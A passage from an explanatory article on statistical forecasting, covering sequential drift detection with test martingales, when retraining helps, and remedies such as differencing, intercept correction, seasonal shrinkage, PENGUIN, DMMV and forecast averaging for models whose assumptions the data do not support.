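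The update also does not correct the forecast itself. In the AR(1) example with a noise standard deviation of 1, the five-step forecast was 6.7 too low after the shift. An interval centred on that forecast must extend 8.7 in each direction to cover 90% of outcomes, whereas a correctly centred one would need only 2.6. Coverage would return to 90%, but a shop that orders from the point forecast would still order too little. A lasting fall in the miss rate used by the method suggests that the model needs attention, so that rate is worth monitoring too.

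### Betting against the model

Checking an ordinary 5% test every week eventually produces a false alarm. A test martingale avoids this by measuring the evidence against a hypothesis as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets repeatedly against it. If the hypothesis is true, the odds are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues.

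In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) bet against the hypothesis that the order of the observations does not matter. They convert each new error into a rank p, the share of errors so far that are smaller. If nothing has changed, every rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A gambler who expects unusually high errors can place a bet that multiplies their money by 1 + (p − 0.5). A rank of 0.8 multiplies it by 1.3, so 18 such ranks in a row turn 1 unit into more than 100.

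Vovk and colleagues trained models on white wines, then switched to red ones. With a random forest, the median delay before an alarm was 70 wines when they used signed errors and 222 when they used only the size of the errors, which is further evidence for keeping the sign. In some runs, the gambler's money stopped growing because the red wines had become part of the record and no longer looked unusual. A gambler also tends to lose money while nothing changes, which slows the response to a late shift. They therefore adapted CUSUM to compare the gambler's current money with its lowest earlier value.

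These martingales share the weakness of other comparisons between new and old data. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) found that they did not grow when a harmful shift was present from the first observation. Even when the shift came slightly later and reduced accuracy by more than 10%, only a small fraction of them detected it. Newer variants include the weighted martingales of *WATCH* (2025) and those of *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026).

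The gambler can also bet against the forecaster's stated probabilities. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops this approach, which tests the hypothesis that the forecasts are calibrated. The test does not compare the model with its own past performance, so it can detect a model that was overconfident from the start.

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) used sequential tests to check inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Simple forecasts were mostly well calibrated. Bayesian vector autoregressions, a more elaborate group of models, tended to be overconfident and failed clearly in the US during the financial crisis and in the euro area when inflation surged after the pandemic. A single test over all the years can miss such episodes when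 errors in opposite directions cancel out.

This kind of monitoring is less sensitive at long horizons because the forecasts overlap. An alarm at the 5% level requires 20 units for one-month forecasts. For 12-month forecasts, one method keeps 12 separate bets, averages the highest sum each has reached, and requires that average to reach about 135 units.

### Whether an alarm should trigger retraining

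An alarm shows that something has changed, but retraining in response does not always help. Kwak, Jung and Park compared retraining rules on eight forecasting benchmarks in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026). With a linear model on electricity use, a detector based on the KS test triggered 50 retrainings, and the error was 0.1963 both with and without them. With another type of model, retraining when the same detector raised an alarm ranked below never retraining.

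Retraining helped on exchange rates, where the linear model's error fell from 0.0888 to 0.0785 with a fixed schedule and to 0.0776 with Kwak and colleagues' method, which uses past forecast errors to learn when the error is likely to rise. Their method had the best average rank with all three models they tested, but its advantage over a fixed schedule was often small. It also has to wait for outcomes, which takes 96 trading days for these exchange-rate forecasts.

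Retraining after alarms can still save work. In an industrial case study of computer capacity, *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) found that retraining after alarms took less time than retraining every month and was usually about as accurate, though monthly retraining did significantly better in one case. Where demand is stable, even monthly retraining may be more than necessary. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that most models stayed about as accurate when retrained less often, and attributed this to the absence of strong trends or shifts in its two retail datasets.

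## How can a model be built to drop an assumption the data do not support?

A forecaster can restart forecasts from the latest data, estimate how strongly an assumption applies, add a model component that does not rely on it, or average models with different assumptions. Each remedy replaces a fixed assumption with an estimate, which adds noise to the forecasts. As a rough rule, a remedy improves the forecasts when the old assumption is wrong by more than the typical error of the estimate that replaces it.

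### Restarting from the latest level

Suppose a series has independent noise with variance s² around its mean, and the mean has shifted by δ. A forecast of the old mean has an expected squared error of s² + δ². The last-value forecast is right on average, but its error includes the noise in both the latest value and the next one, so its expected squared error is 2s². The last-value forecast is therefore better when the shift exceeds one standard deviation, s, the same threshold as in the AR(1) example.

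In effect, the last-value forecast estimates the new mean from a single observation. An average of the last four values has half the typical error, but at first it includes values from before the shift. The table gives expected squared errors after a shift of 2s, in multiples of s².

| Values since the shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old mean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Last value | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
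| Average of last four | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The smoothed random walk in the comparison with the OBR's productivity forecasts is a similar compromise. Martinez, Castle and Hendry develop smoothed methods of this kind for several horizons in *Smooth Robust Multi-Horizon Forecasts* (2022).

Economists usually want to keep the rest of their model, so they difference it, which means subtracting last period's equation from this period's. In an equilibrium-correction model, average growth and the equilibrium are the same in both equations, so they cancel:

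change in growth = α × (last period's change in the gap) + change in noise

The formula no longer contains an old equilibrium for the forecast to return to. Hendry considers a cruder method that also drops α and forecasts that the latest growth rate will repeat.

In Hendry's money-demand example, money holdings grow by about 5% in the first period after the shift and 4.5% in the second. The old model's forecasts remain off by 5 percentage points on average, while a forecast that repeats the latest growth rate is off by only 0.5 points in the second period. The table shows root mean squared errors for one-step growth forecasts, including the noise, which has a standard deviation of 1.5%.

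| Forecast | No shift | One period after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium-correction model | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| Latest growth repeated | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Differenced model | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Hendry calls the extra noise of the last two methods an insurance cost and argues that it is harder to justify with more frequent data, because more observations then separate one shift from the next. For example, suppose shifts in the simple series are three standard deviations (3s), and the forecaster needs four observations to notice a shift and correct the mean. Each shift then adds 4 × 9s² = 36s² to the total squared error of the mean forecast, while the last-value forecast has an extra s² of squared error every period. The two break even if a shift occurs every 36 observations, which is nine years of quarterly data but only three years of monthly data.

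### Correcting the intercept

An intercept correction adds a model's recent errors to its constant term. The AR(1) in the section on stability, for example, forecasts 20 + 0.8 × the previous value. If its latest error is 3, the forecaster raises the 20 to 23. For an AR(1), this gives the same forecasts at every horizon as differencing the model.

The table gives the mean squared errors from applying this correction to the earlier example, in which the mean shifts from 100 to 110 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The last two columns cover dates after the series has settled at the new mean.

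| Forecast | 1 step, no shift | 10 steps, no shift | 1 step, after shift | 10 steps, after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged AR(1) | 9.0 | 24.7 | 13.0 | 104.4 |
| Latest error added | 18.0 | 204.0 | 18.0 | 204.0 |
| Average of last four errors added | 11.3 | 69.5 | 11.3 | 69.5 |
| Last value | 10.0 | 44.6 | 10.0 | 44.6 |

Adding only the latest error makes the forecasts worse even after the shift. The true constant has risen by 2, but an estimate of that rise from a single error has a standard deviation of 3, and a ten-step forecast multiplies the mistake in that estimate by about 4.5. In the money-demand example, the shift changed the next growth figure by more than three standard deviations, so adding one error was enough.

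A misreported latest value causes similar trouble. If a statistical office publishes a figure 5 too high, the ten-step forecast rises by 0.5 with the AR(1), 5 with the last-value forecast and 23 with the differenced model. In *Robust approaches to forecasting*, Castle and Clements analyse measurement errors, among other problems, to work out where such methods are likely to perform well.

Castle and colleagues tested differencing on simulated series of 45 observations, most with two breaks, using 10,000 series per setting. Differencing greatly reduced one-step forecast errors about half the time. But when they differenced the true model, it was often no longer the most accurate method.

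### Estimating how strongly an assumption applies

A forecaster can use a unit-root test to decide whether to difference a model. Fildes and Allen (2004), in *Levels, differences and ECMs*, note that economic model builders disagree about the value of these tests. One drawback is that a test forces a yes-or-no choice, often on weak evidence.

A damped trend model can keep part of a trend. Its factor φ ranges from 0, which means no trend, to 1, which means a full trend, and the forecaster can choose the value that gave the smallest past errors. But software often limits φ to between about 0.8 and 0.98, so it can drop the trend entirely only if it also compares the result with a separate no-trend model.

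A weight on the seasonal pattern works similarly. Suppose a forecaster estimates each month's seasonal effect by averaging five years of data, so the estimate has a fifth of the noise variance. The forecaster then multiplies it by

weight = seasonal variance / (seasonal variance + noise variance / 5)

Here the seasonal variance measures how much the true monthly effects differ. The table shows the squared error that each treatment adds to a forecast, with all variances expressed as multiples of the noise variance.

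| True seasonal variance | Season left out | Full estimated season | Weighted season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

In practice, the forecaster also has to estimate the weight, which adds some error. A standard shrinkage formula still keeps the added error in the first row below 0.04.

A program that chooses a seasonal period needs "no period" as an option. Otherwise, a program that compares cycles of 7, 12 and 24 steps will select the best-fitting one even when all three are false. A statistical criterion such as AIC adds a seasonal pattern only if the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty for the extra coefficients. In 60 months of pure noise, AIC would still add a false 12-month season about 6% of the time. The stricter BIC would almost never do so, but it would usually leave out a real season with half the variance of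 the noise, even though including it would improve the forecasts.

### PENGUIN's optional cycle

*PENGUIN* (Sun, Chen and Sun, 2026) builds a preference for cycles into a neural network but lets part of the network work without it. The network uses attention, which scores how relevant each block of history is to every other block and gives higher-scoring blocks more weight. PENGUIN subtracts a penalty from each score. The table shows the penalties for different distances between blocks, before PENGUIN multiplies them by a fixed factor.

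| Distance in steps | 1 | 12 | 23 | 24 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with no period | 1 | 12 | 23 | 24 | 48 |
| Penalty with a period of 24 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network therefore gives more weight to data from the same time on earlier days when the period is 24 hours, and to recent data when there is no period. PENGUIN calculates attention in several groups. Each group can have its own period, and one can use the distance penalty alone.

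Sun and colleagues removed these penalties one at a time. The table gives mean squared errors averaged over four horizons.

| Data | No penalty | Distance only | Periodic groups only | Periodic groups plus one distance group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.407 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.387 |
| Electricity use | 0.171 | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.166 |
| Weather | 0.234 | 0.230 | 0.227 | 0.226 |
| Transformer, 15-minute | 0.267 | 0.264 | 0.260 | 0.262 |

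On road traffic, more than half of the total gain came from the distance penalty, which does not rely on any assumption about cycles. Keeping one group free of periodic information made almost no difference on any dataset. All four datasets have a daily cycle, so the comparison shows that this safeguard does little harm when a cycle is real but does not test whether it protects against a false one.

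Sun and colleagues also tested PENGUIN with wrong periods. The test on hourly traffic was mild because the supposedly wrong periods of 72, 96 and 144 hours are all whole numbers of days. The test on 15-minute readings from another transformer dataset is more informative. The correct period of 96 steps gave an error of 0.343, four wrong periods gave 0.347 to 0.349, and using no period gave 0.349. A wrong period therefore lost most or all of the benefit of the right one, but was no worse than using no period. This is probably because the penalty only adjusts scores that the network learns, so training can partly overcome it. Folding is more rigid because it fixes which past values each forecast can use.

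For exchange rates, Sun and colleagues switched off PENGUIN's periods by hand. Its average error was 0.340, lower than that of most competing networks but higher than the 0.285 of MTLinear, a linear model. At 96 days its error was 0.093, compared with 0.081 for the last-value forecast in the audit described earlier. Sun and colleagues did not report a version with a false period on these data, so the result does not show how much switching the periods off helped.

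### DMMV's second branch

Some forecasting models turn a series into a picture. VisionTS, for example, cuts the series into segments, places them side by side as columns of pixels, and uses a network trained on photographs to fill in the missing columns on the right. *Multi-Modal View Enhanced Large Vision Models for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that the method works well only if each segment contains a whole number of periods. On an artificial wave with a period of 24 steps, the squared error was 0.001 with segments of 24 steps and 0.002 with segments of 48. With seven other segment lengths, it ranged from 0.043 to 0.221.

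Their model, DMMV, adds a linear branch that works on the numbers directly. In its better version, the image network first reconstructs each half of the history from the other half. It reproduces mainly the repeating part, and the linear branch receives what is left over. DMMV then combines the two forecasts:

forecast = g × image forecast + (1 − g) × linear forecast

Training sets the gate g to a value between 0 and 1.

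DMMV had a lower average squared error than VisionTS on all eight datasets, by 0.6% to 5%. The gains were smallest on electricity use and road traffic, which have strong cycles. The table shows what happened when Shen and colleagues gave both branches the same input instead of splitting it.

| Data | Image model alone | DMMV | DMMV without the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness, weekly | 1.482 | 1.407 | 1.712 |
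| Weather | 0.225 | 0.217 | 0.219 |
| Transformer, hourly | 0.407 | 0.395 | 0.408 |
| Transformer, 15-minute | 0.344 | 0.340 | 0.338 |

On the illness data, adding a second branch without dividing the work between the two produced worse forecasts than the image model alone. This dataset has only 966 time steps, which is little data for learning how two overlapping branches should share the forecast. On the 15-minute readings, which provide far more data, dividing the work made almost no difference.

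The second branch only partly removed the preference for whole periods. When Shen and colleagues varied the segment length, DMMV was less sensitive than VisionTS on the weather and hourly transformer data but about equally sensitive on the other two datasets. They suggest that the gate may give the image branch too much weight. The gate is also a single trained number, so it cannot change when one series loses its cycle. The eight datasets did not include exchange rates, and the only evidence on weak cycles is one plotted example from transformer data.

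### Averaging models with different assumptions

A forecaster who does not know which assumption is right can average forecasts that rely on different assumptions. The table gives expected squared errors, in multiples of s², for the earlier series of independent noise around a mean that may have shifted.

| Size of shift | Old mean | Last value | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
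| s | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2s | 5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 3s | 10 | 2 | 3.5 |

The average beats both forecasts when the shift is between about 0.6 and 1.7 standard deviations. Outside that range, it does better than one forecast and worse than the other. After a large shift, it still has half the old mean's bias.

Results from the M4 competition support averaging. Makridakis and colleagues reported that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. A plain average of three exponential smoothing forecasts, one with no trend, one with a full trend and one with a damped trend, had an error of 12.6%. The damped-trend forecast, the best of the three, had an error of 12.7%. The gain is tiny, but nobody had to know beforehand which of the three would do best.

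Castle and colleagues used a more elaborate combination, Cardt, as a benchmark. It averages a damped model of changes, an autoregression and a moving-average model that halves the trend, then refits an autoregression to the result. In forecasts of British wage growth from 2010 to 2018, Cardt's root mean squared error was 1.25 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for a simple autoregression and 1.89 for an economic model based on inflation and unemployment. This comparison covers only nine annual forecasts, so it adds little to the M4 evidence.

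Combinations can also give more reliable intervals, as the classical one did against TimesFM-3 on monthly M4 series.

Averaging helps less when the models share a false assumption. If two forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the error variance by 25%. With a correlation of 0.95, the reduction is only 2.5%. On the S-shaped series that levelled off near 200, the three pretrained models' final forecasts average 124, still a large false decline.

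### When a tighter constraint is the better repair

The main objection to all these remedies is that they bring back the variance that the assumption removed. A false assumption can even give better forecasts than an accurate but poorly estimated alternative. Suppose a series grows by 0.3 a month plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. After 24 months, the estimate of monthly growth has a standard error of 2/√24 ≈ 0.41, which is larger than the growth. The table shows the effect on a forecast 12 months ahead.

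| Forecast | Unavoidable error | Error from treatment of growth | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no growth | 48 | 13 | 61 |
| Add estimated growth | 48 | 24 | 72 |

The forecaster does better by assuming no growth, even though the series grows. With 60 months of data, the error from estimating growth falls to 9.6, and including growth becomes the better choice.

Castle and colleagues give two real examples, using models of British wage growth and unemployment fitted to data from 1862 to 2009. They allowed for past breaks in two stages, first letting the level change, then also considering changes in how strongly each series responded to past inflation or past unemployment. The table gives typical errors in percentage points.

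| Model | Wages, fit to past | Wages, forecast | Unemployment, fit to past | Unemployment, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No breaks | 3.8 | 1.89 | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| Breaks in level | 2.6 | 3.36 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Changes in response also considered | 2.5 | 2.59 | 0.81 | 0.40 |

For wages, the breaks greatly improved the fit but made the forecasts worse, so the rigid model was the better choice. For unemployment, a change in the response reduced the forecast error by about 40%, although it fitted the past no better than a change in level. Fit to past data would have been a poor guide in both cases, which is another reason to compare candidate models on forecasts from many starting dates.

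Wright's proposal for US job statistics is a tighter constraint of this kind, since it limits how much one bad winter can change the seasonal pattern. Soft symmetry constraints penalize departures from symmetry without forbidding them, though they too sometimes did worse than an unconstrained network.

Pretrained models can also limit the variance, because they learn from many series instead of estimating everything from one short history. TimesFM-3's small worst-case error on short-horizon tests suggests that this can work. However, further training of Chronos-2 on many patterns at once brought only small gains, so this approach does not guarantee a fix.
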